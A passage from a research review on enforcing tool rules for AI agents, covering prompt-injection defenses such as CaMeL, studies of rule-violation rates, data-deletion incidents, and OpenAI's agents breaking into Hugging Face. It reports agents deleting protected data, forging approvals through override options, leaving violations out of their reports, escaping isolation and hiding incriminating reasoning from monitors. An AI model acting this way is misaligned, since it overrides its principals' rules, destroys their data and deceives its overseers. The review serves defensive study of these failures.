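Researchers usually test such defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks with tools while some of the data contains planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defense, reports lower task performance from an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack,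 compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, so this 30% completion rate is not a reliable estimate of how much work it can do.

Part of the difficulty is that the agent has to plan before reading anything. This is manageable when the task is to find an address and send a file, but much harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the next step often depends on what appears there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, points at which the program chooses between different steps. Plans for AgentDojo averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can influence which branch the program takes but can't add a new one. A plan with 40 branches therefore leaves more room for outside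 influence than a plan with 4. The paper also reports that CaMeL's guarantees don't automatically carry over when agents call other agents, and proposes an extension that tracks the origin of data passed between them.

An advantage of writing the whole plan first is that software can check it before anything happens. CaMeL's own policies check each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with approval from the incident response team. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL discovers this at the last step, after the agent has done all the work before it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a model of every path the program could take and tests it against rules such as this one:

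Always(isolated(*host*) ⇒ approved(*host*, isolation))

The rule is that the program must never disconnect a computer without approval. If some path through the program breaks this rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model, which can add the missing request for approval and try again. As a precaution, the check treats loops as if they could stop or continue at any point, so it also rejects some safe plans.

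## How often models keep to tool rules

Developers could skip much of the work of writing policies, checking plans and confining tools if models reliably followed written rules. Researchers who tested this in 2026 reported violation rates from 0% to almost 90%. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but a lot of it comes from how the researchers set up the tasks and what they counted as a violation.

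### A list of permitted tools in the prompt

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested one of the simplest tool rules, a list of the tools an agent may use. Uppala collected 507 tools in MCP format from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labeled each by area of work, such as payments, messaging or analytics. Each simulated agent had a role in one area. Uppala then wrote 200 adversarial tasks for which the most suitable tool was outside the agent's area. For example, an analytics agent received a request that called for a payment tool. Some tasks named the forbidden action openly, while others implied it, included a claim of special permission for it, or led up to it with a harmless first step.

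Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received between 71 and 182 tools from both areas and no rule. In the second, it received the same tools and a system prompt that listed the permitted ones and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

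| Model | No rule | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

Models in the "no rule" condition weren't told which tools were off limits, so their results don't measure disobedience. The paper's abstract obscures this by reporting violation rates of 48–68% even when models were "explicitly instructed not to" use the tools, although only the allowlist condition included that instruction.

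The allowlist cut Llama's forbidden choices from 132 to 8 and Claude Haiku's from 137 to 23. Qwen improved much less, and on tasks that only implied the forbidden action, it did no better with the list (58% forbidden choices) than without it (52%). Claude Haiku had the most trouble with claims of special permission, choosing a forbidden tool in 22% of those tasks despite the list.

Uppala concludes from three models that a model's general capability doesn't predict how well it will follow an allowlist. That is too few models to establish the conclusion, but the results do show that a developer can't assume a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

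### Hiding the forbidden tools

Uppala's proxy is a small gateway that applies the policy twice:

1. The agent presents a signed token that states its role.
2. When the client requests the list of tools, the proxy verifies the token, looks up which areas the role covers, and returns only the tools labeled with those areas.
3. When the model calls a tool, the proxy checks that tool against the policy again before passing the call on.

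The check at call time is needed because a model can name a tool that was never on its list, either by inventing the name or by finding it in planted text. In Uppala's tests on a single machine, the proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list. Listing 500 allowed tools in the prompt instead would add more overhead, which Uppala estimates at about 25,000 tokens per request.

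The proxy's 0% follows from its design, because a model can't choose a tool that it hasn't received. The result would be the same for any model and any number of tasks, so the experiment measures how unreliable the prompts were. The proxy's guarantee depends on its code, labels and policy being right. Uppala also assumes that the service issuing the tokens is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. The proxy doesn't help if the agent hands its task to another agent with broader rights.

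It also controls only which tools an agent may use, so a developer would still need a check like ScopeGate's on the values in each call.

### When the model is free to decline

The biggest weakness of the main experiment is that Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task. A model that recognized a forbidden request couldn't refuse it or ask the user about it, and could obey the allowlist only by calling a permitted tool that didn't fit the request. Assistants in normal use can reply in words, so the allowlist violation rates may well be too high.

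Uppala also ran tests in which the models could choose not to call a tool. The tests used 100 requests that the agent's permitted tools couldn't satisfy and 140 ordinary requests that they could.

| Model | No call on an unsatisfiable request: allowlist | Same, with proxy | Ordinary request completed: no rule | Same, with allowlist | Same, with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 29% | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
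| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% | 86% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 99% | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

Claude Haiku made no call in 99% of the unsatisfiable requests, with or without the proxy, so the proxy had almost nothing to prevent. This is good evidence that forcing a choice inflated its violation rate, but not proof, because Uppala doesn't report how often the models chose forbidden tools in the 200 adversarial tasks when they were free to decline. Claude Haiku also completed fewer than a fifth of the ordinary requests, so it may have broken few rules because it was reluctant to call tools at all in this setup.

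Llama, by contrast, called a tool in 71% of the unsatisfiable requests even with the proxy. Those calls could only go to permitted tools, so they broke no rule, but they couldn't do what the user wanted.

Filtering may have made Qwen worse at ordinary requests. It completed 85 of the 140 with the allowlist and 68 with the proxy, although the proxy never denied a permitted call. Uppala attributes such differences to the change in the tools the model could see. Qwen also made far fewer calls on unsatisfiable requests when the proxy was on, so the shorter tool list may have made it less likely to call tools in general. Llama did slightly better on ordinary requests with the proxy. A developer who filters an agent's tools should therefore retest it on ordinary requests.

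Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small models from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the small model in Anthropic's 2025 range. Their failure rates are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. They are more relevant to companies that run agents on cheap models. Cheap models also did much worse than flagship models in Mellafe Zuvic's tests.

### One set of deletions, three violation rates

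Leong tested many more models in the same project that produced the reference monitor. The main experiment covered 29 endpoints, each a model as offered by a particular service. Each agent had a tool for deleting files and a stored memory, which contained a record that protected a project folder and a planted record that falsely claimed authority for a cleanup. Leong ran 50 versions of the planted record about ten times each per endpoint, for a total of 14,294 valid trials.

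How often did the agents break the rule? It depends on which deletions count.

| What counts as a violation | Average across endpoints | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A deletion call that names the protected folder | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% |
| A deletion call that names the protected folder or a folder containing it | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
| Any deletion call | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

Leong chose the narrowest definition before collecting the data, and the original paper reported only the 1.21% rate. But the planted records didn't name a folder, and the models usually picked the folder containing the protected one. On a real computer, deleting that folder would normally delete the protected one too. In the corrected version, dated October 20, 2026, Leong therefore gives all three rates and asks readers not to cite the original's headline results.

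The 12.9% figure is the most useful one for someone who wants to keep the files, but Leong settled on its definition after seeing the data, and the deletions were only simulated. A server's developer could make the same mistake found in the narrow definition by checking only for the protected folder's name, which would have caught 164 of the 1,823 calls that covered the folder.

The agents' own accounts wouldn't have reliably revealed the problem. Two other models read what the agents wrote in 1,647 of the trials that the narrow definition had missed. In 62% of those trials, the agent reported a deletion but stated or implied that the protected folder was safe.

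Rates varied widely around the average. Eight of the 29 endpoints never deleted the protected folder or a folder containing it, while 13 did so in more than 5% of trials, and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 41%.

These agents also had a system prompt that didn't prohibit deletion. The protection was in a memory record, which a model might reasonably give less weight. In a separate test, all ten endpoints often deleted files after reading an ordinary stored request that claimed no authority. Much of what Leong measured may therefore be a general readiness to act on stored text rather than belief in a false claim of authority.

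In another experiment, agents had read-only instructions that explicitly banned deletion. Across 15 models, 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%) contained a deletion call. GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of those calls, and 12 of the models made none. A clear prohibition in the system prompt probably helps a great deal, but the difference between 12.9% and 1.76% doesn't measure its effect, because Leong also changed the planted records. When a different model wrote the planted records, the rate across 34 models was 3.68%, and GPT-4.1-nano made most of the deletions.

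A rate of zero can also be misleading. In one message format, Gemini 3 Flash Preview never deleted the files in the attack trials, but it also deleted them in none of the 50 trials where the deletion was authorized, so its rate of zero isn't evidence that it would resist an attack.

Results for the same model name also changed over time. GPT-5.2 made forbidden deletions in none of its trials in July 2026, in 24% on August 14, and in 9% two days later. Leong can't say why, because the scripts or wording also differed between dates. Leong worked alone and released no code or data with the corrected version, so others can't yet check these figures.

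### How a small rate adds up

Llama's 4% with an allowlist may sound tolerable. If an agent faces *n* independent attempts and breaks the rule with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. An agent that received one adversarial request a week would reach 50 attempts in about a year.

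| Violation rate per attempt | Chance of at least one violation in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 4% | 87% |
| 11.5% | 99.8% |

The 4% is uncertain because it comes from 8 violations in 200 tasks. Uppala's 95% interval of 1.8–7.7% gives a chance between 60% and 98%.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is adversarial, that the violation rate stays the same, and that attempts are independent. Independence is the most doubtful assumption because Uppala ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Repeating one task 50 times would therefore mostly repeat one result. If all 50 attempts were effectively the same, the chance of any violation would be 4% rather than 87%. The expected number of violations per 50 attempts would still be two, but they would be concentrated in a few agents that failed every time instead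 of spread over many.

Leong's data suggest that real attempts fall in between. Some models deleted files almost every time they encountered certain planted records and almost never when they encountered others. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would do better than the formula predicts. But most requests an agent receives are not adversarial, so the 4% does not apply to every tool call.

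Unlike a model, a server's check treats the same call the same way every time. It reliably refuses a forbidden call that it correctly covers, but if the check has a gap, the call will keep getting through until someone fixes it.

### Rules that block the task

Models also break rules when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a rule prevents them from finishing their work. They built seven fictional organizations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which the agent could complete the task only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one. The agent could instead do part of the work and report back.

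The researchers varied where the rule appeared. Sometimes the user stated it in the request, and sometimes it was in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also varied how strongly the setup encouraged the agent to finish. In the "persistence" condition, the agent received instructions to keep going until the task was complete, and if it stopped early, the software sent it back to work up to six times. Averaged over 12 open models, the violation rates were:

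| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool. Another model reviewed a sample of 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents usually cited the user's goal as justification.

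These models had the context and acted against it, which weakens the argument that the model is the best place for a rule because it has the most context. The results also suggest that people who rely on written rules should put them in the request itself. Lee and colleagues didn't test rule files or MCP server instructions, which the host supplies automatically, so models might follow those more often than rules in a document that the agent has to open.

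Many of the simulated tools had a check that the agent could override. They blocked a payment or release that lacked approval, then offered an emergency option that required only a written reason. The judging model found that using this option was the most common way agents broke the rules, in 52 of 178 cases. In one run, an agent recorded an approval that the finance chief had never given, and the tool accepted it. In another, the tool refused to let an agent sign in someone else's name, and the agent then used the emergency option. An override like this has the same weakness as a confirmation field that the model fills in.

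The six models with the most violations often left them out of their final reports. None disclosed the violation in more than 9 of its 19 or 20 judged runs.

The scenarios were deliberately harsh. Every task with a rule forced a conflict, and the agent couldn't reach an approver. Ordinary work usually offers a permitted way to finish, so these rates don't estimate how often an agent will misbehave in office tasks. With persistence, GLM 5.3 violated document rules in 1.0% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7%. Training can evidently produce a model that mostly stops when it should, even under this pressure.

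Unlike Lee and colleagues' study, *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) included several proprietary models. It gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks with a written statement of what was off limits. Here too, the agent could reach the goal only by violating the limits. The estimated share of runs with a violation ranged from 13% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 66%.

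A model did much of the judging and tended to overcount violations. Correcting for that lowers the rates for the two Claude models to about 23% and 62%. The model with the lowest rate, Trinity Large Thinking, could complete only 12% of the tasks even without limits, so its low rate may partly reflect a lack of skill. The tasks also resembled hacking competitions, and some models may have treated them as a game.

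Caldwell and colleagues wrote each limit both as a casual message and as a formal document with headed sections. The formal version made no significant difference overall. This result gives developers little reason to expect that rewriting an ignored rule in more official language will work, though they often try it.

### How models respond to a refused call

*AgentLTL* (2026) tests software that checks whether an agent makes its tool calls in the required order. When the software blocked a wrong call and returned a warning, five of seven models followed the rules better over the whole task, with the largest gains among the weakest models. Two strong models did slightly worse. Average accuracy rose a little. Ending the task at a violation was the worst option for four of the seven models, because they had no chance to correct themselves.

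The models rarely kept attempting a call after the software had blocked it. This is reassuring if the worry is that agents will keep attempting a refused deletion, but rules about the order of calls seldom make a task impossible. In *Unfinished-Bench*, where tasks were impossible within the rules, some agents looked for another way to complete them.

Leong's monitor did more to block unauthorized actions than to reduce the models' attempts at them. In 150 trials, the planted request arrived in a validly signed record, but nobody had issued a token for the deletion. The models attempted deletions in 105 of these trials, and the monitor refused every attempt, all of which would otherwise have succeeded.

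In other trials, the models attempted 83 operations on files outside a token's scope. A check that compared only the text of the file path would have allowed 34 of them. The monitor also checked where each path actually led, and it refused all 83. The only unwanted deletions it allowed were within a token's scope.

The monitor seems to have prevented little legitimate work. The models carried out 120 of 150 authorized deletions, and most of the shortfall came from a limit on how much text they could write. When Leong raised that limit, they carried out 144.

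### The newest models

OpenAI reports much better figures for its own recent models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at GPT-6 Astra's release in September, adds that the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

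The improvement from 48% to 0% came on the kind of impossible task that caused many violations in the other tests, and it is the best evidence so far for relying on training. But OpenAI designed the test in response to a known failure, so its developers knew what to fix, and a model that does well on it can still fail in different situations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, even when the task stated the scope explicitly.

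OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If violations become rarer but harder to detect, measured rates will become less reliable, because researchers often rely on written reasoning to learn what a model did. They can avoid this problem by counting the calls that reach a server.

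New models don't always follow rules better than their predecessors. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas, according to Zeff's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it was worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

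Both faults are directly relevant to a rule such as "ask a person before deleting anything". A developer who had put that rule in a prompt and tested it on GPT-6 Astra could have found the same wording less effective after upgrading. OpenAI's tests caught the regression before release, which counts in favor of model developers who measure this behavior and act on the results. A company that builds on such models has to trust that those tests will also catch the next regression, or retest its own rules with every new model.

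## What public incidents show about missing checks

Tests measure how often models break rules, but the harm from a broken rule depends on what else could have stopped the call. Public incidents provide some evidence about these other safeguards. Most of the well-documented incidents are deletions, and in several the user had given the agent a rule that should have prevented the deletion.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

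PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, which customers depend on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

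The agent had explicit safety rules. In a message that Crane reproduces, it cited one rule against guessing and another against running destructive commands in Git, the version-control software, unless the user explicitly asks. Crane writes that these rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's rules for the project.

The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

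At least two checks were missing. Nothing limited the token to managing domains, and Railway's API, which programs use to control the service, carried out the deletion immediately. The same deletion made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Crane doesn't mention an approval prompt in Cursor, so it is unclear whether Cursor asked anyone for approval before sending the request.

The deletion appeared to have erased the recent backups too, so PocketOS used one that was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

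Railway took two days to recover the data, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Railway then gave its API the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to clarify how much access each kind of token gives.

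### The agent's confession

Crane calls the agent's message a confession, and most of the press coverage quoted it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. When asked why it did something, a model writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation so far. That explanation may be correct, but it isn't a record of what led to the action.

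Railway's own account supports the claims that the token was stored on the user's machine, that it had the widest access available, and that the API acted on the deletion request immediately. The evidence for the agent's reasons is much weaker, because only the agent's message indicates that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging alone.

The message also makes the violation sound more clear-cut than it was. The quoted rule about destructive commands covers Git, and a storage volume at a hosting company has nothing to do with Git. Anyone reading the rule for its purpose would still have stopped to ask. Models are supposed to be better than fixed checks at applying a rule by its purpose, but this one did so only after the violation.

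### Who was to blame

Crane blames both vendors, but Railway more, because he sees its faults as built into the design. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he writes. He wants enforcement in the API, the token system and the code that handles destructive operations. His requests include a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The API had always run any properly authenticated request, because customers' automated deployment scripts relied on that, so it ran the agent's request too. The company had already built protections against accidental deletion, but the agent used an old route that lacked them. Abdelwahab also partly blames how agents work. They act on an interpretation of the task, which can drift, and they may not recognize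 that a business depends on the volume they are deleting. In his statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token.

Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, for a single workspace or project. He says the right kind existed but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens he describes restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A project token for managing the production site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the production data.

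Other people blamed Crane. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that some critics thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That reply fairly describes the problem with ambient authority, since the agent could use any credential in the files it could read.

The case supports enforcing rules outside the model, but not particularly in an MCP server. The agent sent its request straight to Railway's API, the only place the request had to pass through, so a check in an MCP server or gateway would never have received it. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" there. But installing that server would still have left the old token in Crane's files.

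### Delaying deletions

Railway's API now accepts a request to delete a volume and removes the volume from use, but Railway keeps the data for 48 hours in case someone wants it back. Railway chose this delay instead of requiring a person's approval for every deletion through the API, which is roughly what Crane wanted. Staff confirmed the grace period in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's support forum.

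A delay has some advantages over an approval prompt. Railway doesn't have to work out whether a request came from a person, a script or an agent, or whether it was sensible. Automated scripts keep running, and nobody has to approve dozens of harmless deletions. The user's decision is also easier because they can see what the deletion did, such as stopping their reservation system, instead of having to predict it when a prompt appears.

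The delay also protects people from their own mistakes. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported on Railway's support forum having deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the API "bypasses this safeguard" in the dashboard. So Railway's staff knew about the gap before an agent triggered the PocketOS deletion. A 48-hour delay would have helped in both cases.

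A delay before permanent deletion would not have prevented the outage at PocketOS, because the database would still have been offline until someone restored it. Someone also has to notice the loss before the delay ends, which is likely for a reservation system but much less likely for an archive that people open twice a year. Customers who have to erase leaked passwords or personal data may also need to delete them immediately.

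The delay covers only the kinds of deletion Railway built it for. In May, a customer posting as docrocket-mad lost the data in a production database and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, citing Abdelwahab's post. A reply on the forum explained that the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume, which Railway controls, whereas this time the volume was intact and a valid instruction inside the database had removed the data. Railway couldn't reverse that unless the customer had set up backups. The customer replied that Abdelwahab's post arguably gave the impression that Railway protects against more than it does.

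Railway offers a separate feature for this situation, point-in-time recovery, which the customer has to turn on beforehand. According to Railway's documentation, it continuously archives the database's changes in separate storage, so the customer can return to any moment the archive covers.

Delays are also much less useful for actions that take effect outside the service. A server can wait two days before erasing a volume without inconveniencing anyone, but few users would accept a two-day wait for every email or payment.

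### Other agents that deleted data

In an earlier case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software, when it deleted his database. Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that the tool "ignores all orders". Those orders were text for the model to follow, and evidently no check outside the model stopped the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced new safeguards, including automatic separation between development and production databases.

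After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database. He recovered it manually anyway, and suspected that the agent had made up its answer or didn't know about the option. This is another reason for caution about the PocketOS confession, because an agent that has just caused damage is a poor source on how it happened or whether it can be repaired.

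The largest deletion by number of files reportedly happened in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a Reddit post, since deleted, in which a developer wrote that Claude Code had erased 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has independently verified the account.

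An AI coding agent repairing software that analyzes stock-options data had to rebuild a test environment. The developer had told it, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original." According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the test environment contained junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they led to.

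The missing check was a limit on where deletions could take effect, like the one in Leong's monitor. A sandbox that allowed changes only to the copy should also have stopped the deletions. The project's Git history was damaged beyond recovery too, and the developer had no remote backup. SC Media UK reports that other developers criticized the missing backup, but doesn't mention any change to Claude Code in response.

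On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, his syllabus for the current term and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. Nothing limited Claude to the file it was supposed to edit, and as far as the reports show, Baude had given it no rule about deleting files.

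Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files in its own system. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he shared the story as a public service announcement. He hasn't disclosed which Claude model he used or how it had access to his files, so the cause is unclear.

Where the spare copy was kept made a large difference in these cases. The September developer's file history was on the same machine as the files, and the agent destroyed both. Crane thought the same had happened to PocketOS's recent backups, but Railway says that they only looked unavailable and that it also keeps disaster backups at another site. Baude's spare copies were in a system that the agent's deletions didn't affect. Cross concludes that the safety net has to be outside the agent's reach, which costs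 little and works whatever the reason for the deletion.

### Disobedience and honest error

These agents seem to have failed for different reasons, though news coverage tends to describe them all as rogue. Replit's agent, by Lemkin's account, disobeyed its orders. The agent in the September case seems to have tried to follow its instruction but misjudged which files were in the copy. A person who doesn't know about junctions could make the same mistake.

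In the PocketOS incident, the agent showed poor judgment by deleting a volume without asking, which went against the evident purpose of its rules. If its explanation is accurate, it also didn't know that the volume held customers' data, because it thought the volume belonged only to staging.

The distinction matters because some safeguards work against only one of these failures.

| Safeguard | The agent ignores a rule | The agent is wrong about what it is deleting |
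|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording, or more training to obey | May make violations rarer | Does little, because the agent already thinks it is complying |
| Approval prompt | Works if the user reads it and refuses | Works only if the prompt shows what the call will really affect |
| Access limited to the files the task needs | Blocks deletions outside those files | Blocks them too, if the software checks where each path leads |
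| Delayed deletion, or a copy kept elsewhere | Lets the user restore the data | Lets the user restore the data |

The second column gives a reason to keep outside checks even if models become more obedient. A perfectly obedient agent could still have deleted the 48,000 files. Training models to check what a folder really is before they empty it could also help prevent errors, but that would improve their skill rather than their obedience.

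Approval can also fail to catch mistakes. If the September agent had asked for permission to clear a folder inside the test copy, the developer would probably have agreed, since that was the task. The approval prompt would have needed to show that the folder led to the live project. The model may not have that information, but software can check for it.

After an incident, it is often hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. The evidence about the agent's intentions may come from the agent itself, and the user may have reasons to overstate how clear the instructions were. Limited access and backups have the advantage of not requiring anyone to identify the kind of failure first.

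### OpenAI's evaluation incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organization METR. Agents joined despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so it was not an honest error about scope.

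OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening the limits around its models. In October it announced that frontier models would have no internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). On November 18 it described its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. There, OpenAI acknowledges that current research doesn't yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the company therefore depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, with access to the internet and the company's own code, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, along with classifiers and continued monitoring.

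OpenAI also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops. A tool check that refuses a call when the check breaks down follows the same principle.

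An incident on September 20 shows why a central halt could help. An agent in training got past part of its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

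A halt that takes thirty-five seconds can help during an attack that lasts for days, but it would have been too slow for PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. In the September file deletion, someone would have had to notice the problem and order a halt within the first minute or so to save even some of the files. A halt can stop an agent from continuing, but a single destructive call needs a check before it runs or a way to undo it afterwards.

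### What incidents can't show

Researchers can't use these cases to calculate how often agents delete things they shouldn't, because nobody publishes the number of calls that went well. That number must be enormous, given how many prompts a single developer can face in a day. The experiments on violation rates do have a known number of trials, but their tasks are artificial.

Incidents are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it does. Crane stresses that PocketOS was using a leading model with explicit safety rules, which he says is the setup vendors recommend. One such case is enough to show that this setup doesn't guarantee safety. But a company deciding how much to spend on checks would also want to know whether the risk was one in a thousand sessions or one in ten million, and one case can't show that.

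Reporting also favors dramatic failures. By the end of April, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. The customer who had deleted the wrong volume through the same API eleven days earlier received one reply from Railway's staff. The technical failures were nearly the same, but Crane's story included an AI agent and a confession. Anyone who counted news stories would wrongly conclude that only agents cause this problem.

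Checks that work usually go unreported. If a server refuses a deletion and the agent moves on, the user may not notice. News reports therefore can't show how many deletions existing checks prevent, or how often those checks block legitimate work. They probably also give deletions too much attention compared with leaks, because people notice a missing database within minutes but may not notice that an agent sent a private file to the wrong person.

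First reports can get the cause wrong. In May, a customer told Railway that its AI agent had replaced a volume of production data with an empty one (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). A later reply in the thread confirmed that the data was still there and traced the fault to database corruption from an outage the day before the report. A reader who saw only the title would have counted this as another case of an agent destroying data.

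Corrections don't always reach the records that researchers use. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Its AI-generated summary lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. Researchers who relied on such summaries would overstate the permanent harm and miss the evidence that backups worked.

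## Whether the tool server can be trusted to enforce

Railway could delay deletions because it runs both the API and the storage behind it. Many MCP servers come from developers who have no such control. A user finds a server online, installs it and gives it access to files or accounts. If the developer of the `delete_files` server is dishonest, the server can show the prompt "Delete 3 files?" and delete 30 once the user approves. The approval check doesn't protect the user in this case, because the dishonest server runs it.

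People who want the host to enforce the rules mainly object that if a server checks the agent, someone must also check the server. People who want the server to enforce them are usually thinking of one run by the company that already holds the data, so much of the dispute is about who runs the server.

### The official threat categories

The current edition of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Best Practices* lists the known risks of MCP deployments and sets rules for each. Most of these risks involve OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. After the user agrees, a sign-in service called an authorization server issues a token, which the program sends with each request.

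| Category | Where trust fails | What the guide requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confused-deputy proxy | A server connects many clients to an outside service under one identity, so the service can take the user's consent for one client as consent for another | The server MUST get the user's consent for each client before it contacts the outside service |
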